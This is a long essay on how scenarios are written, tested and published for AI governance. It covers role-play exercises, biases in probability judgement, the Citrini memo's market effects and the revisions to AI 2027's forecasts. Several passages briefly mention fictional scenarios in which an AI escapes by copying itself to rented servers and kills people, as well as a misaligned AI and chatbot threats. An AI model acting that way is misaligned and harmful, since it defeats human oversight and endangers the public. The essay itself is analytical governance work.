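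Responding to criticism, one of the writers came close to revising Plan A, saying it would still work reasonably well with far more private computing and without its ban on releasing the most advanced models for download. The critic had attacked a detail that the plan didn't need. A list of the essential details would have prevented this dispute.

Krier complains more broadly that anyone can design a scenario to favour the outcome they want. The writers reply that doing this coherently is very difficult, and that they often had to give up ideas they liked that conflicted with other parts of the plan. The missing inspection technology supports their reply. But a scenario can be consistent even if its author misjudges what China wants.

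### Opponents who make their own moves

A lone author decides what both the inspectors and the cheats will do. In a role-play exercise, someone else plays the cheats. One person might play the American president, another the Chinese leadership and a third the head of an AI company, while a facilitator decides what follows from their choices. The treaty's author may expect China to accept inspections, but the player representing China can refuse, demand something in return, or accept and hide some chips.

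*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys the ways people study the future of AI, from films to expert panels, and concludes that realistic role-play receives too little attention. That finding led directly to Intelligence Rising, a role-play exercise about AI futures. The AI Futures Project also runs a tabletop exercise, which it values because each player follows the incentives of an assigned role, so the resulting story is roughly in equilibrium. The group used such exercises to prepare both of its big scenarios.

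The game in which players invented reliable lie detectors best shows what playing out a scenario can add. It produced a new way to make a treaty work and, as a side effect, a coup that someone proposing a treaty would probably not have included in their own scenario.

Games are much worse at showing how often something would happen. RAND's 52 sessions covered nine crises, about six sessions each. If players reached an agreement in four of six games, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 96 percent, even if the games were a fair sample. They wouldn't be, because every session shares the same rules and often the same facilitators. Two hours of play also shows little about whether an agreement would hold for eleven years.

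Results depend heavily on who takes part. Avin warns that they vary with the players' expertise and the facilitator's skill, and that gaps in players' knowledge can derail the discussion. An American official playing China will act on an American idea of Chinese interests. Friedman suggests that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers of AI and still prefer weaker systems under their own control to better ones shared with foreigners. If no one in the group has considered this, they could play many times without trying it. In a game about a treaty, it would be worth recruiting people who have worked with the Chinese government and offering a prize to whoever cheats without being caught.

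### Leaders who don't act in their country's interest

Some readers think the equilibrium question rests on a mistake about governments. One told the AI Futures Project that it fails for leaders such as Donald Trump, and attributed his tariffs and changing export rules to ego or whim. This reader argued that a public insult from Xi Jinping could transform American policy without changing American interests. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, Csaba Tóth made the related point that politicians are rational about winning elections, which is different from being rational about policy. If voters come to hate AI companies, a candidate who promises to take over the companies could beat one who promises a complicated deal with China. Tóth noticed that *AI 2040* has no such takeover, although a president would have strong motives for one.

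The AI Futures Project replied that it uses the question only as a sanity check and doesn't claim the world is in equilibrium. If a plan works only when a major actor acts against its incentives, that counts against the plan, but the plan's author can answer by giving reasons to expect that behaviour.

That defends the question well, but Tóth's example shows that "the United States" is often the wrong actor to ask it about. Presidents, senators, companies and voters each have their own interests, and so do factions in the Chinese government. Another reader proposed naming who in the story has the authority to pause, inspect and enforce, and who can overrule them. For the treaty, this would mean asking what a senator gains by voting to ratify it.

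The objection also calls for a second test, because a plan can fail not only if it needs someone to be irrational but also if it needs everyone to be sensible. Mutually assured compute destruction could fail in this second way, since one frightened or unstable leader could set it off over a quarrel unrelated to AI. A writer can check for this by going through the finished story, having one leader at a time make a foolish decision, and seeing whether the treaty survives.

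## Checking whether the stories have distorted judgement

Writing or reading a story about the future can make people think that future is more likely. Psychologists have been measuring this effect since the 1970s, and management researchers have tested whether planning with several scenarios improves decisions. Their experiments covered elections, floods, fisheries and mobile phones, not AI, but they give some idea of how a story about a treaty on AI training might affect its writer and the official who reads it.

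### Why detail makes a future seem likelier

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated how likely the same break was together with a Russian invasion of Poland. A break with an invasion can't be more likely than a break with or without one, but the second group's estimates were more than three times as high. The effect was smaller on another question the forecasters answered and on one that 245 students answered.

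| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged it | Event alone | Event with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns more than 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

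The figures are averages (geometric means) from separate groups, so no individual forecaster gave contradictory answers. Some forecasters in the second group may have forgotten that Poland was under martial law, and could reasonably have thought a break more likely once reminded. If so, the first group had overlooked an obvious way for the event to happen, and had probably overlooked others that nobody mentioned. Whether or not that happened, an estimate of the chance of a treaty means something different depending on whether the person giving it has just read a story about one.

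A causal link between events seems to make people much more likely to misjudge their combined probability. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58 percent chose it. When the heart attack and the age belonged to different men, only 29 percent of another 90 students made the mistake. Planners want each event in a scenario to follow from the ones before it, so a well-made scenario has the same kind of link that misled these students.

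An unexpected motive can have a similar effect. Other students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman. In one group, 23 percent thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. The share was 50 percent in a group whose version added that he killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police. Scher and Thiergart's war-threat story also relies on an unexpected motive. China's fear of losing the race explains well why the United States would accept a limit despite its lead, and readers may overestimate how likely the story is because the explanation is clever.

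Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge how likely both are, and that the first judgement raises the second. In an earlier example, a treaty had a 45 percent chance if a serious AI accident happened, but the chance of an accident followed by a treaty was 11 percent. Someone who reads a story that opens with the accident may estimate the chance of both as much closer to 45 percent.

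They also warn that using scenarios to judge probabilities favours outcomes that result from a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. This is a particular danger in scenario scrutiny, where the writer describes a proposal succeeding. If a treaty could fail in 20 independent ways, each with a 3 percent chance, it would fail about 46 percent of the time, even though no single failure would seem likely enough to write a story about.

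### Imagining an outcome and splitting it into parts

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without a detailed story. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game but didn't change their predictions of the team's record, so the effect doesn't always appear.

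Some of the students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made no further difference. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely once it is easier to imagine. If so, telling readers that a scenario is not a prediction may do little to protect them, since they still have to imagine the events to follow the story.

Several stories about the same outcome can also make it seem more probable by spelling out different ways it could happen. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler report that people judge an event more probable when someone spells out its parts, and less probable when someone spells out the parts of the alternative. For example, an official might give a treaty a 15 percent chance. If a researcher then asks separately about a treaty after an accident, after a threat of war, after a change of government and for any other reason, the same official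 might answer 8, 6, 5 and 4 percent, which adds up to 23 percent. If the researcher instead lists the ways talks could break down, the official might give the treaty a 10 percent chance.

This complicates the break-even calculation in which five routes to a treaty, at 3 percent each, together justified research that no single route could justify. Someone who judges the routes one at a time will probably rate each too highly. A higher total isn't always a mistake, since the list may include routes the official had forgotten. Judging routes separately can also make the total too low. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite sometimes add up to more than 100 percent and sometimes to less.

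Philip Tetlock found that after political experts worked through scenarios, their probabilities added up to far more than 100 percent. Econlib (2006), an economics site, summarises a chapter of his book on expert judgement that describes the exercise, which covered the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Beforehand, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for the possible futures of Canada added up to 158 percent. The exercise had the strongest effect on specialists who were "foxes", Tetlock's term for open-minded people who don't rely on one big theory. Foxes usually predict better than "hedgehogs", who do rely on one, but hedgehogs were less affected here because they tend to scoff at odd possibilities.

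The experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, which made their forecasts less accurate. This is weaker evidence against scenarios than the total of 158 percent, which would have been wrong whatever happened to Canada. Canada stayed together, so anything that made experts take a break-up more seriously would have made their forecasts worse, and the same exercise would have improved them if Quebec had left.

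### Whether scenario planning helps

By 1981, 38 percent of the 1,000 largest American companies said they used scenario planning. Yet *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three experiments on whether it influences managers' judgement, all with students as participants. Most of the other evidence consists of success stories, which, according to *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention*, don't show the method's limits or why it works.

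Two of the three experiments measured confidence, with opposite results. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, had MBA students forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin and give a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios. This is an improvement if their first ranges were too narrow, as people's ranges usually are. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things like the world's population and Chicago's murder rate decades ahead. Students who used one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues point out that Schoemaker had no control group, and that the MBA students were probably more familiar with their task.

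*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to decide differently when the same choice is worded as a loss instead of a gain. Scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated their own decisions, and people may well feel they have decided well after an interesting exercise.

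Phadnis and colleagues then tested scenarios on experts. American transport agencies invited company executives, government planners and others to one-day workshops about which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next 30 years. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios and kept a similar mix of professions in each group. The experts advised on every investment a few days before the workshop, again after working through their assigned scenario, and again after hearing about the others.

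At an ocean port, experts changed 71 percent of their judgements after working through one randomly assigned scenario. Of the changed judgements, 63 percent became more favourable when the expert's group had found the investment useful in its scenario, compared with only 31 percent when it had found the investment wasteful. Part of this difference may come from counting the same opinion twice, since each expert's vote helped decide which investments the group considered useful. But the experts were answering whether the agency should make the investment, not whether it should do so if that scenario came true, so they had let the scenario change their general advice.

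Hearing about the other scenarios didn't change the experts' average confidence, which was 81 percent both before the workshop and at the end, even though most individual judgements had changed. But the experts became more interested in keeping options open. In a workshop at a federal agency, 27 experts chose between committing to specific projects and more flexible ways of investing. The share of recommendations for specific projects fell from 65 to 50 percent, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 percent. There was no control group because the agencies needed everyone's advice, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect.

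In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a way to manage a fishery, using a computer tool that presented the uncertainty as either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group was significantly more likely to choose robust strategies, which performed well over the full range of uncertainties. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures. Lempert helped develop robust decision making, so he had reason to hope for this result, but the study at least had a proper comparison.

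Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a business simulation in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Imagining several futures helped players give up a strategy that had worked before.

Scenarios made forecasts less accurate in an experiment where the best forecast was known. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, showed 68 business students 20 weeks of sales for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week. The researchers had generated the figures by adding random variation to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Students who saw only the figures missed it by 17 units on average, compared with 11 for ordinary forecasting software. Students who also read a best-case and a worst-case story missed it by 23 or 24, depending on how extreme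 the stories were, and made worse production decisions as a result.

The students apparently favoured whichever story matched the latest week's sales and discounted the other. An official who compares a fast and a slow AI scenario just after an impressive new model comes out could similarly favour the fast one. The stories also did not make students more cautious. With or without them, nearly every student greatly underestimated how much sales varied.

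The largest test of accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to about 45 minutes of scenario training, the same amount of probability training, or no training. In the first year, nearly 1,600 people took part in this comparison, which covered 85 questions about world events. The scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, use decision trees, avoid predicting too much change, and keep the probabilities of competing outcomes from adding up to more than 100 percent.

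Scenario training improved accuracy, but probability training improved it more. Among people working alone, forecasts made in a question's first week had an average Brier score of 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. The tournament's version of the score is twice the one used earlier, so answering 50 percent every time gives 0.5. The researchers kept only the probability training for the second year.

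### Why the findings seem to conflict

Imagining one vivid story tends to make people believe it more. Working through several contrasting stories can loosen fixed expectations, but it doesn't cancel that increase in belief. Tetlock's experts considered many futures and judged all of them too likely. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that when people based a forecast on one scenario, also seeing an opposite scenario made the forecast more extreme and increased their confidence in it.

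Much of the conflict between the findings disappears if we separate studies of people's choices from studies of their probability estimates. Scenarios helped people choose robust strategies for a fishery and abandon a failing strategy in a simulation, and transport planners chose more flexible options after using them. When researchers asked for forecasts or probabilities, the results were mixed at best, except when the forecasters had also learned rules for handling probabilities.

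Schoemaker thinks scenario planning works because two biases partly cancel out. People are too sure of the future they expect, and detailed stories make other futures seem more likely than they are. This would explain why Tetlock's foxes did so badly. They had less overconfidence to correct, so the stories mainly added error.

The benefits for choices may depend on a similar coincidence. According to *Overcoming strategic persistence*, the exercise worked by making players believe in a new strategy. That belief helped in a simulation that required a change, but it would have done harm if the old strategy had still been the best one. Phadnis and colleagues did not measure whether the flexible transport investments turned out better. Alarming scenarios might help a government that is complacent about AI, but they might lead one that already worries about many risks to spread its money over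 too many of them.

### How far the results apply to policy research

The forecasters in Istanbul and Tetlock's political experts showed these distortions too, so students' inexperience can't be the only cause. A bigger difference between the participants and policy researchers is that most participants read or imagined someone else's story once and had little to gain from any particular answer. A policy researcher may spend a year writing a scenario and often wants it to support a conclusion they have already reached. The time spent and the wish for a particular conclusion could both easily make the distortion worse, though we can't tell from these experiments by how much.

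Strong prior views also make people less likely to change their judgements. In the port workshop, experts changed only 37 percent of the judgements they had been certain about, compared with 71 percent of all judgements. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because someone who is already certain can't become more certain. But a researcher who has argued for treaties for years is probably similar to these experts, and writing one story in which a treaty fails may not change their mind.

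An official who reads a single published scenario is in much the same position as the transport experts before they heard about the other scenarios, when their advice moved towards whatever their own scenario favoured. Scher and Thiergart offer three stories, but all of them lead to an international regime. If *Support Theory* is right, reading several routes to the same outcome should make it seem more likely, especially since none of the stories describes how a regime might fail to come about.

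The studies showing better decisions are harder to apply to AI governance. A player in a business simulation learns within a few rounds whether a new strategy works, but someone who recommends inspections of AI chips may wait ten years to find out. A company can also adopt a strategy once its managers come to believe in it, while a treaty needs the consent of people who never took part in the exercise.

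### Checks for writers and reviewers

A research team can ask reviewers to estimate the probability of an event before they read a scenario about it. For example, reviewers might estimate how likely the United States and China are to have a binding limit on training runs in force by 2035, then read the scenario and answer again. If the average estimate rises from 10 to 25 percent, the reviewers should be able to name something they learned that justifies the change.

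Phadnis and colleagues used before-and-after questions of this kind, so such questions can probably detect a change of mind. They don't show which answer is better, and none of these experiments tested whether returning to the first answer makes people more accurate. With enough reviewers, the team could question a random half before the story and the other half after it, much as Tversky and Kahneman compared separate groups. This would show the story's effect without the risk that people stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

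Requiring the probabilities of the alternatives to add up to 100 percent has better support, though Mellers and colleagues tested it only as one part of their scenario training. The alternatives must not overlap, and they should include "something else" so that nobody has to fit an unexpected future into one of the stories. If a planner gives a treaty 30 percent but the alternatives, including the treaty, add up to 158 percent, scaling them all down in proportion gives the treaty 19 percent. That would change a decision with a break-even probability of 20 percent. Scaling is only a rough correction, because the planner may have overestimated the treaty more than the other outcomes, so it is better to ask the planner for new estimates.

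Asking reviewers how many of a hundred possible futures contain a treaty could also help. Tversky and Kahneman found that people make fewer errors about combined events when they think in frequencies, and *Support Theory* reports that splitting an event into parts then inflates their estimates less. If the team mainly needs a probability, training in how to estimate one is probably a better use of an hour than another story. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent over four years of tournaments. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

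Writing an opposing story of equal length is a popular remedy, but the evidence that it improves forecasts is poor. When Goodwin and colleagues gave students pairs of stories of roughly equal length, the students' forecasts got worse. The contrast effect is another reason for caution. An opposing story is still worth writing when a team has to choose a policy, since the fishery study suggests that thinking about several futures helps people notice how a choice could fail. But the team should collect its probability estimates before anyone reads either story.

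The opposing story should also be a plausible alternative. For the attack story, it could be the version in which the two governments race instead of negotiating. A story in which AI progress stops would be easier to dismiss. The equal length matters because a detailed story of success will probably seem more likely than a one-paragraph story of failure just because it has more detail. The experiments on detail did not test this directly, but it is a reasonable inference from them.

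The suggestion to mark the details an argument depends on is also only an inference. To find them, the writer can remove one detail at a time and ask whether the conclusion still follows. In the attack story, the number of deaths and the way the AI escapes could change without affecting the need for verification. But the argument does need two governments that both want a limit and don't trust each other to keep it. A reviewer can then judge the probability of those conditions from a plain list that leaves out the cyberattack and the rented servers. A team could test this check by giving some reviewers the list and others the full story. If those who read the story give the same conditions a much higher probability, the unnecessary details are probably influencing them.

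Nobody in these studies tested what happens when a sceptic chooses one of the futures. The reason to try it is that writers with a preferred conclusion are poor judges of which future would most weaken it. For a report on verification, the sceptic should be someone who thinks treaties on AI are a distraction. The sceptic should also write the story or approve its final text, because the report's writers could otherwise accept the sceptic's choice and then describe it so implausibly that no reader takes it seriously. The writers could still insist that the sceptic's story be as plausible as their own.

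## Publishing scenarios and revising them as events unfold

A team can run all of these checks before publication and still have little control over how people read the scenario. In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small American investment research firm, published an AI scenario and stated plainly that it was not a prediction. American share prices fell the next day, and several news outlets cited the scenario as one reason.

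### The Citrini memo

Citrini posted the scenario online on Sunday 22 February, written as a memo to investors from June 2028. It describes two years in which companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI. The dismissed workers buy less, so companies earn less and dismiss more people. Formerly well-paid borrowers stop paying their mortgages, American unemployment reaches 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500 share index falls 38 percent from a peak in October 2026. The firm called this "a scenario, not a prediction" in its preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces.

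On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1 percent, the Nasdaq 1.1 percent and the Dow Jones 1.7 percent, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Some companies that Citrini had named fell much further, with American Express losing 7.2 percent, DoorDash 6.6 percent and the private equity firm KKR 8.9 percent, according to CNN figures quoted in Observational Epidemiology's *Traders who have ignored threats to Fed independence, erratic trade policy* (2026).

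Investors had other news to consider that day. On Saturday, President Trump had announced a 15 percent tariff on imports, after the Supreme Court struck down his earlier ones. IBM fell 13.2 percent when Anthropic published a tool for COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. The security company CrowdStrike fell 9.8 percent amid worries about another Anthropic tool, which finds flaws in software. The Associated Press report *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs and investors dump* (Choe, 2026) explained the day's trading without mentioning Citrini, while Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) attributed the sell-off mainly to the memo.

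The falls in the named companies are the best evidence that the memo had an effect, since tariffs are an unlikely reason for a food delivery company to lose about 7 percent of its value in a day. Nobody can tell how much of the index's 1 percent fall the memo caused, though the economist Paul Krugman thought it might have played a role. His *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compares the memo to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened some listeners despite occasional reminders that it was a drama. Historians have since argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic, which is a good reason to be cautious about the Citrini story too.

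A disclaimer could hardly have kept investors calm. A trader who thinks the memo is nonsense may still sell if other traders seem likely to take it seriously. A small probability also matters when the loss is large. An investor who raises the probability of Citrini's scenario from zero to 10 percent has a reason to value the index almost 4 percent lower (10 percent of the 38 percent loss).

The firm's founder, James van Geelen, later gave the scenario a probability of 10 to 15 percent and regretted naming individual companies, according to a summary of a Bloomberg podcast, *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026). By then, other people were making their own estimates. Prediction markets defined the scenario as at least three of five economic conditions coming true before July 2028, and Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* reports that traders put the chance at about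 30 percent in late March. The two figures may not describe exactly the same event, but readers would have had a better starting point if van Geelen had published his estimate on the first day.

### What the rebuttal got right

Two days after the memo appeared, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply by its strategist Frank Flight, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It mocks the idea that anyone could infer the future of employment "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario. Citrini had claimed no certainty, so professionals, too, were reading the memo as a forecast.

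Part of the reply counts against the scenario only if the scenario is read as a forecast. Flight points out that job advertisements for software engineers were 11 percent higher than a year earlier and that daily use of AI at work was steady. These figures are good evidence that mass replacement hadn't begun by early 2026, but much weaker evidence about what will happen by 2028.

Other parts apply to any scenario, because a scenario has to make sense. Flight argues that replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power, which would push up its price until some workers were cheaper than the AI. He also points out that somebody must buy the extra output when an economy produces more. If workers' incomes collapse while output rises, investment, government spending, exports or spending by the AI's owners must make up the difference. Citrini's memo describes output that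 never reaches ordinary consumers but doesn't adequately explain who buys it.

The accounting doesn't rule out a slump in which output falls as well. Krugman thinks AI could cause one if the people and firms that lose from it are so deep in debt that they cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He saw no evidence for this. But the memo depends partly on debt, including $13 trillion of home loans, as *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains. How much office workers owe is therefore a more useful question for judging the scenario than whether van Geelen is an alarmist.

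Flight ends by listing the conditions needed for AI to cause a lasting fall in demand. Adoption would have to speed up greatly, AI replace nearly all labour, governments do nothing, companies find little to invest in, and computing power grow without limit. Citrini might dispute some of these conditions, but the original memo should have included a list like this.

### Who read AI 2027

Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Kokotajlo has since testified to a Senate subcommittee, on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project.

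This shows that the scenario reached policymakers, which most research on AI governance never does, but not that it changed any policy. Vance could have given the same answer without reading it, and no public evidence seems to connect a particular law or order to it. Better evidence would be an official document that relies on the scenario, or an official who changed position after reading it and explained why.

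### Stories that change the outcome

The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear it is failing and withdraw their money. Citrini's memo could work the same way on a small scale. If lenders read it and stop renewing loans to software companies, some companies that could have repaid will default.

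A self-defeating story has the opposite effect. Suppose a government reads the memo and prepares generous support for dismissed workers, and the crisis never comes. Critics will call the memo a false alarm, and it will be hard to tell whether they are right. Writers can make this easier to judge by naming in advance the actions they think would prevent the outcome. If nobody takes those actions and the crisis still doesn't come, the story was probably wrong.

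Stories about an arms race are the most worrying kind for AI governance. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that talk of a race can do harm even if no race exists. People who believe they are in one may neglect safety and lose patience with public debate, and the talk may start a real race. The American "missile gap" is a precedent. Around 1960, politicians demanded more missiles to catch up with the Soviet Union, which was in fact behind.

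Defenders of such stories reply that people can't avoid a danger that nobody has described. One ending of *AI 2027* has the race leading to human extinction, which gives readers little reason to want to win the race. Fiction may have helped in this way before. In October 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a class of missiles, though nobody knows how much the film contributed.

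Both sides can be right about the same story. Suppose two governments must each decide whether to race or hold back, and each values the results as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Result for one government | Before reading | If racing seems likely to end in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| It races, the other holds back | 8 | 5 |
| Both race | 4 | 1 |
| It holds back, the other races | 0 | 0 |

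With the first set of values, a government should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. At two-thirds, holding back and racing are both worth 6.7 on average. If a story lowers each government's estimate from 70 percent to 60, both will race, and the story will seem to have been right. With the second set of values, the threshold falls to one in six, so both should hold back even at 60 percent.

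A story about a race can therefore lower trust in the rival and make winning seem less valuable. Its effect depends on which of these the reader remembers. Vance's answer to Douthat was about the rival. A writer worried about this could spend more of the story on what happens to the winner, and include a moment when one government offers to stop and the other has good reason to believe the offer. If the rivalry is real, leaving it out would be a mistake, because officials would then plan for cooperation that isn't coming.

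### What to publish with the story

Readers of a published scenario need to know its purpose, its likelihood, the framing choice it supports, the conditions under which that choice would be wrong, and some signposts. A signpost is an observable event, named in advance, that shows whether the world is moving towards or away from a scenario. The example below shows how this information might look for Scher and Thiergart's attack story, in which an escaped AI kills hundreds of people and two governments agree to limit training runs. The probability and thresholds are invented.

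| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To show that research on verification could matter. The story is not meant to justify a treaty. |
| Likelihood | Very low for these exact events. About 20 percent for some crisis that makes both governments want a limit by 2032. |
| Framing choice | Study international verification before domestic regulation. |
| Wrong if | One government would rather race after an attack, or dangerous training runs need too few chips for inspectors to find. |
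| Signposts towards | The two governments open formal talks on training limits. A cloud company finds an AI system that has copied itself to rented servers. |
| Signposts away | Someone trains a leading model on fewer than 1,000 chips. |

A writer who won't give a probability should explain why, for example by saying that experts disagree about how fast AI will speed up research. Readers then know which part of the story to distrust. Some parts of a story may also be more likely than others, and should be labelled accordingly. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team tried to make the broad outline its best guess, including the timing, the misalignment of the AI and the government's involvement, then filled in details it knew were individually unlikely. He recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals the AI develops in the story. A short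 table of such judgements would help readers more than a general statement that the future is uncertain.

The title needs as much care as the disclaimer, because many more people will see it. Citrini and the AI Futures Project both put a year in their titles, and readers took the year as a forecast. Someone who sees only the title *AI 2040* could easily conclude that the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2040, but in the scenario it arrives that year only if governments follow the group's advice. Real names attract attention in the same way, which is one reason the leading company in *AI 2027* has an invented name.

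Good signposts are hard to choose. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project named several that it would watch that year. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up research on AI software by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026, and the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation. The group also planned to track the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. It expected that even with all this information, nobody could say confidently by the end of the year whether an intelligence explosion would begin in 2027.

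Outsiders can easily observe revenue but not the speed of AI research, which is much more closely connected to an intelligence explosion. METR could estimate that speed at Anthropic in November 2026 only because the company gave it access to internal data. Writers should therefore say who will be able to observe each signpost. If only a few companies can observe one, that is a good argument for requiring them to disclose it.

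### How the dates in AI 2027 moved

The AI Futures Project has kept an unusually full record of how its views have changed. The table shows the median dates that two of its forecasters gave for AGI, which they define roughly as AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The dates come from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
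|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when drafting began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, on publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of humanity. Some compared the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. Some also attributed a date from the group's new model to Kokotajlo when the website was showing Lifland's settings. The group conceded that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently. Forecasters can prevent much of this confusion by publishing old and new figures side by side, using the same statistic for the same event.

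The forecast dates then moved earlier. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, and both moved slightly earlier again in August. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. It gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of AGI before 2028, a sharp change from the medians Kokotajlo and Lifland gave in January.

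The group deserves credit for moving its dates in both directions, since a forecaster who only ever postpones is probably protecting a belief. But the size of the last change is uncomfortable, because it rests largely on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors.

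The grades for *AI 2027* have also changed. The AI Futures Project first put the pace of real events at about 65 percent of the story's. In the story, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, this would take 32 to 51 months, until late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so it moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

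In July 2026, with more data, the AI Futures Project raised its figure to about 75 percent, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at roughly 70 to 90 percent. By November the group thought AI's speed-up of research was about five months ahead of the story, although many other measures had been behind it. A single figure for the pace hides this difference. If the speed-up of research is what causes an intelligence explosion, as the group believes, a shortfall in test scores or company valuations should matter much less.

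The writers graded their own story, and some of the grades required judgement. For example, they had predicted no more incidents as extreme as the threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made in 2023, not counting behaviour that users deliberately provoked. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users had partly provoked this, and the writers left it unclear whether it counted. An outside grader might have been stricter. Choosing the grader before the story is published would be better still.

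### When a wrong date matters

In Scher and Thiergart's war-threat story, set in early 2026, an AI can do almost any remote job. Nothing like this happened. Figures that Citadel Securities collected that February showed more jobs for programmers and steady use of AI at work.

The missed date does little harm to the framing choice, because the two writers offered the story as plausible, not likely. Suppose they thought events like these had a 5 percent chance of happening by early 2026 if their general view of AI was right, and no chance if it was wrong. Since the events didn't happen, the odds that their view is right should fall by only a twentieth. If they had put the 5 percent figure at 90 percent instead, the odds should fall by nine-tenths.

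The story was meant to show that an agreement might still be needed even if the United States had a secure lead. Whether it would be needed depends on how China would respond to that lead, and China could respond the same way in 2029. The delay even strengthens the case for some of the research, because chips that report their own location could not have been ready for a crisis in early 2026, about a year after the report came out, but might be ready for a later one.

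A change in the American lead would undermine this scenario much more than a change of date. One critic of *AI 2040* put the lead at about eight months in 2026. If China expects to catch up, it has less reason to threaten war and more reason to wait. A revised version should therefore move the crisis to a later year and explain why the lead would be secure.

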